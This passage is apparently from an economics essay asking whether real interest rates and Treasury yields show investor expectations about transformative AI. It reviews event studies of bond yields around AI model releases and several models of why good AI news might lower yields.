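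Several earlier studies, including work by Schmelzing, by Lunsford and West, and by Borio and colleagues, found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues object to how these studies measured expected inflation. Inflation-linked bonds are recent, so historians of interest rates usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have used the latest figure, 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, making the estimated real rate one percentage point too low. The risk of default can also raise measured real rates. Schmelzing's series shows them rising sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders probably feared that governments would not repay them.

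The criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully discredit the longer record. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) points out that real returns seem to have fallen over centuries that included periods of rapid productivity growth, such as the 1920s. It also suggests that owners of capital may capture little of the gain from a fundamental invention, as may have happened with Gutenberg's printing press. A study that uses only inflation-linked bonds avoids the measurement problem, but it leaves out every previous technological revolution except the computer.

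The evidence on extinction is thinner because there is no record of how likely investors thought it was. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another Malawian study, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. But someone who expects to die early can still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave no heirs.

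Evidence from the Cold War comes closer to a shared danger, but it is mixed. The forum post cites a few studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. The paper describes most of the same literature as finding that they saved more, though one comparison of 19 rich countries found the opposite. Nuclear war is also a different kind of danger, since many people would expect to survive it and would want savings if they did.

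### Growth through new kinds of goods

The formula's growth term assumes that an extra dollar means less to people as they get richer, which may be false if AI gives them new things to buy. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, uses the example of television, which has become cheaper and much better. If goods keep their price but improve greatly, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people should save more. Decker concludes that falling interest rates could be a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming.

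Someone who spends $50,000 a year evenly on 100 kinds of goods spends $500 on each. If their income doubles and the goods stay the same, they spend $1,000 on each, and an extra dollar benefits them less than before. If the number of goods worth buying also doubles, they still spend $500 on each, and an extra dollar benefits them as much as before. When the number of goods grows at rate v, the growth term shrinks from γg to γ(g − v).

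In the worked example, suppose new goods absorb all of the 30% growth after year ten. The yearly interest rate then falls to 1%, and investors who are certain of the jump demand a thirty-year yield of only 1.7%. If new goods absorb nine-tenths of the growth, the yield is 3.7%, which is too close to 3% for anyone to notice the difference. So the objection could defeat the test even when the forecast is confident, but it requires a lot of novelty. Consumption would grow about 400-fold over those twenty years, and absorbing all of that growth would take 400 times as many kinds of goods, or a few extraordinary ones. Medicine that added decades of healthy life might qualify, since people would pay almost anything for it. When the Mercatus Center asked Halperin about his hopes for transformative AI, he named biomedical progress and "all sorts of new consumer goods".

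The economist Philip Trammell gave the objection a formal basis in 2023 by showing that new goods can keep the value of extra money high forever, even if consumption grows without limit. He explains that statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by weighting each good's growth in quantity by its share of spending. If people spend a fifth of their money on food, 10% more food raises the total by 2%. This measure is reliable only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same preferences. A forecast of 30% growth in real consumption, measured this way, therefore doesn't determine how much less people will value an extra dollar.

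Chow and colleagues concede that the prospect of rapid growth from beneficial AI would leave real rates unchanged if new goods kept the value of extra money high. They say the same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that enriched everyone equally would not change anyone's relative position. But in both cases a risk of extinction would still raise rates. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would presumably expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. Low rates therefore remain evidence that few investors expect such gains soon, though no one can read their beliefs directly from the rate.

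That seems right. Past growth also came partly from new goods, and real rates still rose with expected growth in the survey data, so the estimate of 0.53 already includes the usual effect of new goods. The objection holds only if AI produces far more new goods relative to growth than past technologies did, and investors expect this.

Other economists change different parts of the model. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that competition for wealth could raise interest rates well before any AI breakthrough. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which gains are unequal, growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

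### Why real yields are high now

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. When Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center on 31 March 2026, the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. By mid-July it was 3.05% (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). On 20 August the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at any such auction since October 2001 (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). These comparisons are less striking than they sound, because the Treasury issued no such bonds between late 2001 and February 2010. The yield had reached 4.40% in the few years before that gap, when AI was not in prospect.

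The ten-year real yield rose from an average of 2.40% in August to 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and has risen further since. The thirty-year yield is therefore probably still around 3%.

Expectations of short AI timelines don't explain the timing of the rise well. In the monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the thirty-year real yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.71% in October 2022. So about two-thirds of the increase up to May 2026 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation, which Halperin thinks probably explains the recovery from the pandemic lows. The monthly average stayed between 2.35% and 2.73% from January 2025 to May 2026, a period that includes the publication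 of *AI 2027*.

The increase during 2026 has several plausible causes, and higher expected inflation is not an obvious one. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real yields. The inflation rate implied by bond prices stayed near 2.4%, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). Inflation may still have contributed indirectly. TipsWatch attributes most of the year's rise in real yields to an inflation shock. Real yields rise when investors expect the central bank to raise interest rates in response to inflation, even if they also expect it to bring inflation under control.

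War and government borrowing have probably mattered too. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps in real yields after the tariff announcement of April 2025 and after the start of the US war with Iran. In *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High*, Baker (2026) points to the cost of that war, a request for $1.5 trillion in military spending, borrowing for data centres, and a premium for unpredictable government. Baker doubts that deficits raise rates directly, but thinks they could do so indirectly if investors expect the central bank to react. Real yields in Britain and Germany are also near their highest in over a decade. 金融界 quotes a bond manager who thinks that defence, energy security and infrastructure matter more in Europe than AI spending.

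Borrowing by AI companies is the cause of higher yields most closely connected with forecasts, and it raises yields whatever households expect. Halperin thinks this borrowing is probably already raising rates, and cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that demand for AI investment will keep real rates rising for a considerable time. Paul Krugman's *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* makes a similar argument about any large acceleration in productivity. If a published forecast persuades a company's managers to borrow, the forecast affects bond yields even if no lender believes it.

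Today's yields could reflect some expectation of explosive growth, but how much depends on what yields would be without it, which nobody knows. The ten-year real yield is 2.91%. Suppose growth might jump to 30% after four years, around the end of 2030. If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, ordinary growth of 2% alone implies a yield of 3%, which leaves no room for any chance of a jump. If γ is instead 0.53, the average of Chow and colleagues' estimates, ordinary growth implies a yield of only 2.06%, and a 14% chance of the jump would account for the rest. But a 50% chance would require a yield of 5.6% with the lower value of γ and 8.2% with the higher one. Smaller accelerations would be even harder to detect. Halperin said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to read from interest rates.

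## Bond yields around AI model releases

If good news about AI raises long-term interest rates, bond yields should rise when an AI company releases an impressive new model. Andrews and Farboodi studied thirty such releases and found that US government bond yields fell around them. Andrews had thought that any effect might be to raise growth expectations, and he called the fall "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

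A model release is news about AI capability, not a forecast of it. The study uses published forecasts at a second stage, relying on Metaculus to judge which releases were good news about the pace of AI progress. It can therefore show that bond investors respond to AI progress, but not that anyone's forecast changed their minds.

### Thirty releases from four companies

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the paper, used 15 release dates. The July 2026 version uses 30, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. All the models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the companies most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Each company had a model in the top ten in more than 60% of the rankings the authors checked. Only major updates to a company's main series of models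 count as releases.

The study calculates yields as if each bond made a single payment at maturity, using ordinary Treasury bonds of one to 30 years and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) of two to 20 years. It tracks these yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and also from 30 before to 30 after.

Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond with a single payment by about 1%, which is a lot for an announcement with no direct connection to government debt.

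Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. According to the paper, some outsiders see models early. METR had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But a week's early access can't explain a fall that began two or three weeks ahead, unless traders also heard rumours or had some other source. Something unrelated to AI could also have lowered yields before the release.

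Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in three-day windows around 17 AI model releases and by 9.0 in fifteen-day windows. Much of the fall in their sample came close to the release, which makes other news a somewhat less likely explanation because it had less time to affect yields.

### How a forecast gives each release its sign

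Averaging all 30 releases mixes impressive models with disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi therefore sort the releases by how the median Metaculus date for general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. They label 17 releases FASTER (the date moved earlier) and 13 SLOWER.

Yields fell significantly only around the FASTER releases. The table shows p-values for the permutation test and for the second test, which shifts the yield series in time. All p-values are corrected for the number of bonds tested.

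| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 FASTER | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 SLOWER | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The time-shift results are weaker, partly because that test can use only 22 of the 30 dates. Looking at two windows also gives two chances to find a significant result, so the paper suggests doubling the smaller p-value. For the FASTER releases, this gives 0.014 with the permutation test and 0.060 with the time-shift test. The first is significant at the 5% level, the second only at the 10% level.

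A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the groups differ. Rank correlations test more directly whether yield changes were related to forecast changes. They compare the order of the thirty releases by how far the Metaculus date moved with their order by how far yields moved. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. With the shorter window, the correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds, 0.59 for twenty-year ones and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds. Yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. With the longer window, the correlations were only 0.15, 0.17 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

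Even the result for the shorter window is probably less certain than 0.003 implies. The test treats the thirty releases as separate observations, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days in November 2025, so their windows capture nearly the same changes in yields and in the forecast. Counting such releases separately makes any agreement between the two rankings look more reliable than it is.

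It is also odd that yields did not rise around SLOWER releases, since bad news should presumably raise yields if good news lowers them. The paper suggests that the SLOWER releases weren't really bad news, and by one measure they were just less good than the FASTER ones. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around SLOWER releases and 1.3 around FASTER ones.

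This idea is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it. The probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so almost all the movement comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Only two of the 13 SLOWER releases came out in those years.

### Shares, corporate bonds and default insurance

If investors had become more optimistic or pessimistic about the economy, other prices should have moved too, but most did not. Around both kinds of release, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price moved about as they would around randomly chosen dates, apart from brief departures early in the window. In 2025 the researchers told MIT Sloan that the S&P 500 rose modestly after releases, but those rises do not stand out in the larger sample.

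Nvidia's lack of response is perhaps the more surprising, since several leading laboratories buy its chips. It doesn't contradict the bond results, because changes in expected profits and in interest rates can have opposite effects on its share price and cancel out. But it means the evidence for a market reaction comes entirely from bonds.

Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies fell around FASTER releases, much as government yields did. Credit spreads widened significantly around SLOWER releases and narrowed slightly, but not significantly, around FASTER ones. When progress disappointed, lenders may have worried about companies that had bet on AI. Andrews and Farboodi are cautious about this interpretation because AI news could change the riskiness of the companies and the government at the same time.

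The price of five-year credit default swaps on US government debt, which pay out if the government defaults, showed no strong pattern, and neither did the value of the dollar. Investors did not trade unusual amounts of Treasury bonds around either kind of release.

### Extinction, abundance or something else

A fall in yields could mean that investors now see a lower chance of extinction, or of a post-scarcity economy where everyone can have whatever they want and money no longer matters. A bond's repayment would be worthless in either future.

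Andrews and Farboodi test this explanation by comparing the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same date. Suppose the ordinary bond costs $60 and the protected one $80, a ratio of 0.75. If investors decide they are 10% less likely to value money on that date, both prices fall by 10%, to $54 and $72, and the ratio is still 0.75. If they instead start to expect less inflation, the ordinary bond might rise to $62 while the protected one stays at $80, and the ratio rises to 0.775. A change in the ratio therefore means that something other than the chance of extinction or post-scarcity has changed.

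Around the thirty releases, the ratio rose for longer bonds. The rise was marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and more clearly significant beyond that. The authors conclude that changing beliefs about extreme outcomes can't be the only cause of the fall in yields, and that investors may have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation. The test doesn't rule out that those beliefs contributed. Ordinary Treasury bonds are also easier to sell than inflation-protected ones, so nervous investors who wanted cash-like assets could have raised the ratio without any change in expected inflation.

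To estimate how large a change in beliefs the fall would require, the authors use forward rates, which are the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending that starts later. For example, the prices of a ten-year and a twenty-year bond imply a rate for lending from year ten to year twenty. The authors assume that AI's effect on long-run growth begins after ten years, and compare how forward real rates changed around releases with how they changed over the whole period.

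The average release came with an extra fall in bond yields of about 0.098 percentage points. Only 1.3% of random calendars produced a fall that large. In the formula r ≈ ρ + γg + δ, the fall could come from lower expected growth, g, or from a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, δ, which here includes post-scarcity as well as extinction. If the whole fall came from growth and γ is 2, expected growth fell by 0.049 percentage points per release. If it all came from δ, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered forward rates more at longer maturities, but there was almost no sign of that.

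Added up over thirty releases, these small changes imply that expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so investors who had expected 2% a year in the long run would now expect about half a percent. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade. Both are hard to believe of people who buy Treasury bonds. The paper calls the estimates surprisingly large and considers other economic models, in which good news about AI lowers yields while growth expectations rise.

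Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same fall in yields. In September 2025 the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title question of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". The paper's July 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously. The blog's answer follows if one accepts the simple model, in which falling yields mean lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. The later conclusion needs only the weaker claim that bonds unconnected with AI would not move around releases unless investors thought AI could affect the whole economy.

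### Open and closed models

The companies in the study keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, release open models, whose numerical weights anyone can download, run and modify. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

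Fifteen trading days after the release of a closed AI model, the thirty-year Treasury yield was 17.6 basis points lower than 15 days before it, relative to trend (p = 0.01). After an open release, it was 12.8 basis points higher (p = 0.06). The difference of about 30 basis points was highly significant. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, with smaller changes. When Björkegren combined all the releases, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

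Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many are Chinese. But a model's Arena score, its distance from the best model of the time, and its country of origin did not explain the difference in how yields moved. Björkegren also drew random groups from the actual release dates, ignoring which models were open, and rarely got a gap as large as the real one. The falls in yields around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most checks, but the rises around open releases were sometimes hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields.

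The difference between open and closed releases makes it harder to interpret the fall in yields as a response to AI progress itself, since both kinds of model use similar technology. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow and invest. Björkegren accepts that the release dates could coincide with other market movements by chance, though the coincidence would have to differ between open and closed releases.

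In this sample too, yields moved in much the same way whether Metaculus forecasters brought their date for general AI forward or pushed it back. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when the date moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. In Andrews and Farboodi's extended sample, which adds 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around FASTER releases, but the result was less statistically significant. That sample leaves out Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI, which may be why its results are less like Björkegren's.

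### PIMCO's 43 release days

PIMCO, an investment company that specialises in bonds, examined the 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model. The changes on those days in the real interest rate for five-year lending that starts five years ahead added up to a fall of about 100 basis points, according to a PIMCO commentary that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in July. The rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period, so it rose by about 200 on all the other days combined.

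The fall of 100 basis points over 43 release days averages 2.3 basis points per day, and those days make up about one trading day in twenty. PIMCO reports no test of whether chance could explain the fall. If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day (an assumed figure), the total for 43 ordinary days would typically vary by about 39 basis points either way. A fall of 100 would then be about 2.5 times the usual variation, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The result also depends on which releases count as important, which PIMCO decided itself. PIMCO manages bonds, so it benefits if clients believe that AI progress is good for them.

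One advantage of the series is that a one-day change leaves out most of the other news that gets into a window of 31 or 61 days. PIMCO also used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for committing their money for a long time. That half need not reflect any change in the interest rates investors expect.

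### Reasons for doubt, and the authors' replies

With only seventeen FASTER releases, one financial crisis could distort the average. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Leaving out any single date made little difference. When they left out some sets of two or three, yields still fell around FASTER releases, but the falls were no longer statistically significant.

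A bigger problem is that some of the 2025 releases are so close together that no method could separate their effects. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash the day before OpenAI released o3-mini, and Claude Opus 4.1 came two days before GPT-5. Even the shorter windows around Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 also include the tariff announcement of 2 April 2025. The authors respond by dividing the sample into three periods: up to the end of 2023, 2024, and 2025. Yields fell around FASTER releases in all three, but the estimates are imprecise because the periods contain only five, three and nine of these releases, respectively. Around SLOWER releases, yields fell in some periods and rose in others.

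Other news could have lowered yields at the same time. The study controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of newspaper articles, including their values over the previous fifteen days. AI companies might also time their releases around events that regularly move bonds, so the study drew its random calendars only from days with a particular kind of event, such as central bank meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or auctions of long-term Treasury bonds. In both checks, the falls in yields around FASTER releases remained significant at longer maturities. This makes a coincidence with the economic calendar unlikely, but the checks can't rule out unscheduled, one-off shocks like the tariffs.

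Choosing the dates also takes some judgement. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren uses 28 March. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, they use the preview in September 2024 and he uses the full release in December. Neither choice is wrong, but a difference of several weeks moves the whole window.

The Metaculus labels have their own weakness, because the forecast and the yields change over the same weeks. Forecasters may have been responding to a different model, a funding announcement or the same economic news that moved bonds. The release of an unremarkable model could be labeled FASTER because a rival published something impressive ten days later. Sorting releases by the early or late end of the Metaculus forecast instead of its median gives similar results, but those measures come from the same people in the same weeks. If forecasters and bond investors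 were both responding to AI news, the labels would still be a rough measure of that news, but they would be less informative about the particular model whose release defines the window.

The maturities at which yields fell are also hard to explain by expectations about the distant future. In 2025 Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested that investors expected AI's effects in a few years rather than immediately. In the larger sample, however, the one-year Treasury yield also fell around FASTER releases (p = 0.02 with the shorter window), and over the longer window inflation-protected yields fell most at short maturities. Short-term yields depend mainly on what investors expect the central bank to do over the next year or two, so some of the fall may reflect expected interest rate cuts, though these wouldn't easily explain the fall in forward rates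 beyond ten years.

The most serious objection is the total size of the effect. Thirty falls of 10 basis points add up to 3 percentage points, if none reversed after the six weeks studied. Since yields rose over the period, other factors would have had to raise them by more than 3 points. Björkegren raised this problem about the earlier version, in which 15 releases implied a total fall of 1.5 points when long-term yields averaged about 4.25%. Including open models reduces the net effect but doesn't solve the problem. Taken literally, his estimates for the thirty-year bond imply that closed releases lowered its yield by about 4.2 points in total and open releases raised it by about 2.9.

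It is also strange for investors to be surprised in the same direction so many times when they knew that AI companies would keep releasing better models. If yields reliably fell around releases, traders could have bought bonds before the next one, which would have lowered yields sooner and weakened the pattern. A partial explanation is that each week without an impressive release is slightly disappointing, so yields could drift up between releases and fall when one arrives. The total effect would then be much smaller than the sum of the falls. PIMCO's figures, which show a fall on release days and a rise on other days, fit this explanation but also fit many others.

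There is therefore fairly good evidence that bond yields fall around the release of impressive closed models, but poor evidence of how much. A fall of a few basis points that investors later partly reversed is much easier to believe than a permanent fall of 10 basis points each time.

### Yields and AI news in 2026

No one appears to have published the same analysis for the models released in 2026. The year would be a useful test, because the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved almost three years closer between June and November. According to The News International, the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 5.34% by early October, its highest since 2002. If that kind of AI news lowers yields, other factors outweighed it by far. PIMCO attributed the rise between late February and the middle of the year mainly to changing policy expectations, and little of it to AI.

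Long-term bond yields reacted differently to two episodes of bad news about AI in the autumn. Yardeni recorded that in the AI scare of 15 October, the ten-year yield fell almost as much as the thirty-year yield, but the two-year yield fell only slightly, so the change was mostly in long-term rates. In the first week of November, investors sold AI shares because they feared stricter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long-term yields hardly moved.

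Brooks argues that yields would have fallen in November if the AI building boom had been holding them up. Because they didn't fall, Brooks thinks government deficits are holding them up instead. The same week is a small test of the opposite view, that good news about AI lowers yields. If so, bad news should have raised them, unless investors respond only to good news, as they seemed to around the FASTER and SLOWER releases. However, neither episode began with a new model, and a scare about regulation or profits can leave investors' expectations of AI capability unchanged.

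## Why good news about AI could lower bond yields

In the simplest theory, real interest rates rise with expected growth and with the chance of extinction, so an impressive AI model should raise bond yields. But yields fell around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. If that theory is right, the releases made investors gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction. Several economists have instead changed the theory's assumptions about who buys bonds, who gains from AI, or how safe government debt is, so that yields can fall on good news.

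### Slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes

The simple theory treats the economy as one representative person. This is reasonable if people can insure one another against every risk, including losing their job to AI, because a bond's price then depends only on total consumption.

Neither lower expected growth nor a lower chance of an extreme outcome explains well why yields would fall after an impressive AI release. Some economists have argued that widespread automation could slow growth, but for this to explain the fall, investors would have to cut their growth forecasts most when Metaculus forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner. A post-scarcity economy also counts as an extreme outcome, and faster progress should make it more likely, so the perceived risk of extinction would have to fall by more than the perceived chance of post-scarcity rose.

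Share prices can't show whether a lower risk of extinction or lower growth caused the fall in long-term rates. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 if investors demand a 7% return and expect payouts to grow by 2% a year. The average release came with an extra fall in long-term rates of 0.098 percentage points. If a lower risk of extinction caused it, the share would rise to about $102. If lower growth caused it and γ is 2, the interest rate would fall by twice as much as growth. Payouts would then grow 0.049 points more slowly, and the share would still rise to about $101. An index that typically moves by 1% a day moves by about 8% over a 61-day window. Averaging thirty such windows leaves a random error of at least 1.4%, so neither a 1% nor a 2% rise would stand out.

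Fear of an AI disaster that people survive lowers bond yields, whereas fear of extinction raises them. If AI might leave most people much poorer while the government goes on paying its debts, a bond is a form of insurance, and people will accept a lower yield on it. This is one part of Andrew Chen's 2026 model of how investors might hedge against AI. A published warning could therefore raise or lower yields, depending on which disaster its readers have in mind.

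### Gains that bypass the people who buy bonds

People can't insure their careers against AI, and many own few shares. Caleb Maresca's 2026 model allows for such differences in who gains from AI. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds don't share in those gains, and their work may lose value. They expect to consume less even while the economy booms, so they save more. In the model, this pushes the safe interest rate close to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

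Suppose, hypothetically, that bond buyers account for 60% of consumption and expect theirs to shrink by 1% a year, while shareholders account for the other 40% and expect theirs to grow by 29%. Total consumption then grows by 11% in the first year. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, the usual formula gives a real interest rate of 12% when applied to total consumption, but 0% when applied only to the bond buyers' consumption.

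Shareholders in this example would want to borrow at a zero interest rate, and their borrowing would push the rate back up. The argument therefore works only if something restrains them, such as limits on borrowing, or wealth so risky that they want safe assets too. In Maresca's model, the extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to more than 20%, which suggests that shareholders bear a lot of risk.

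The model predicts small falls in yields at every maturity, which is roughly the pattern around FASTER releases. The model also fits Björkegren's finding that yields fell around closed releases but seemed to rise around open ones. The profits from a closed AI model go mainly to its developer, whereas anyone can run an open one, so open releases should concentrate the gains less.

People might buy bonds after good news about AI even if they don't expect to lose from it on average. PIMCO suggests that a greater risk of losing their jobs could be enough to make households save more, and contrasts AI with the technology of the late 1990s, which raised incomes widely. There is little sign of higher saving in the United States so far. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the personal saving rate has generally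 fallen since AI came to public attention and is near a historic low. Professional investors could still be buying bonds because they expect households to become more cautious later.

Maresca's 2025 model also gives the gains from AI to the wealthy, but in that model interest rates rise sharply. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour based on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour and the income from it. Capital is therefore worth owning even if it earns little in the meantime. Bonds bring no claim on AI labour, so they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for capital. Because every household saves more, none gains a larger share of the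 AI labour, and they all consume less before it arrives.

Maresca took the possible arrival dates from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and Metaculus. The result estimates what interest rates would be if every household believed those forecasts, expected productivity to grow by 30% a year afterwards, and thought that owning capital would secure a share of AI's earnings. Maresca accepts that the average household probably has very different beliefs about AI. A thirty-year real yield of about 3% is too low for investors to be expecting many years of rates above 10%, so as a group they must reject at least one of those assumptions.

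Unequal gains from AI raise yields if the people likely to lose out can buy capital that shares in those gains, because they will sell bonds to pay for it. If they can't, they will save for years of lower income by buying bonds, which lowers yields.

### Winners who save

The winners' saving could also lower interest rates, even if nobody becomes poorer. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI capital such as data centres does work that people used to do, so a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. They value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is

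r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth doubles, θW becomes two thirds and the rate falls to 2.4%. Workers receive a smaller share of income than before, but their wages rise because companies install more ordinary equipment alongside the AI.

But interest rates rise before they fall. In the model, the economy can reach this richer state only if investors overestimate the returns on capital for a while. Their optimism raises the price of capital, so companies build more of it, and the owners put off consumption to pay for it. This demand for funds pushes up the real interest rate. If investors discover their mistake after companies have built enough capital, the price of capital falls but the data centres remain, and the rate settles at its new, lower level.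 If they discover it too soon, the economy returns to its original state.

In a footnote, Caballero applies the model to the falls in yields around releases. An impressive release suggests that the economy will end up with more capital and therefore a lower interest rate. This could explain a fall in rates for the distant future, but it doesn't explain why short-term yields also fell, since the same release should strengthen the boom and raise rates over the next few years.

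For now, the wealth that AI has created is probably raising interest rates by encouraging people to spend. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between the release of ChatGPT and late July 2026, and the richest tenth of US households own almost 90% of the shares. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that people spend about three cents of each extra dollar of share wealth, which would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. The other 97 cents don't increase the supply of loans, because a shareholder whose shares have gained $100 has no more cash to lend. Caballero makes the same point about capital gains generally. The extra saving in the model has to come from extra income, and much of the income that investors expect from AI is still years away.

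### Faster growth and safer government debt

Kung and colleagues argue that Treasury bonds are partly a bet on economic growth, whereas the explanations so far treat them as safe. The government can repay its debts only from future primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster growth raises revenue a lot but spending very little. The cost of Medicare, the health programme for older people, depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security pensions, once they start, rise with prices rather than wages. Under the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that was 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

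Kung and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, even after allowing for higher interest rates. That is about 4% of the debt's market value of $32.1 trillion. If investors fully priced it in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although the article's notes give 101. Using the 70-basis-point figure, the average fall of 6.6 basis points that they measured around releases would correspond to less than 0.01 percentage points of extra growth. Over all 17 releases in their sample, this adds up to about 0.16 points, which is much easier to believe than the 1.47-point fall in expected growth that the simple theory implies for Andrews and Farboodi's 30 releases.

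The estimate can't hold for large changes in growth, though. The owner of a Treasury bond never receives more than the government promised, so the bond can gain 4% only if investors had lowered its price because they feared default or inflation. If the effect were proportional, half a point of extra growth would lower yields by 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire real yield on thirty-year debt. Kung and colleagues also value the surpluses of the next thirty years at minus $12.5 trillion, so in their calculation the debt has a positive value only because of what the government collects after 2055. An investor who expected an intelligence explosion by 2030 would have little reason to trust estimates that far ahead.

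If good AI news made a US default less likely, credit default swaps, which insure against one, should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year swaps, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Kung and colleagues could reply that their estimate doesn't separate out default risk. They divide the fall of 101 basis points into 39 from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium, and 17 from the value investors place on the convenience of owning Treasury bonds. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from the term premium, which supports them.

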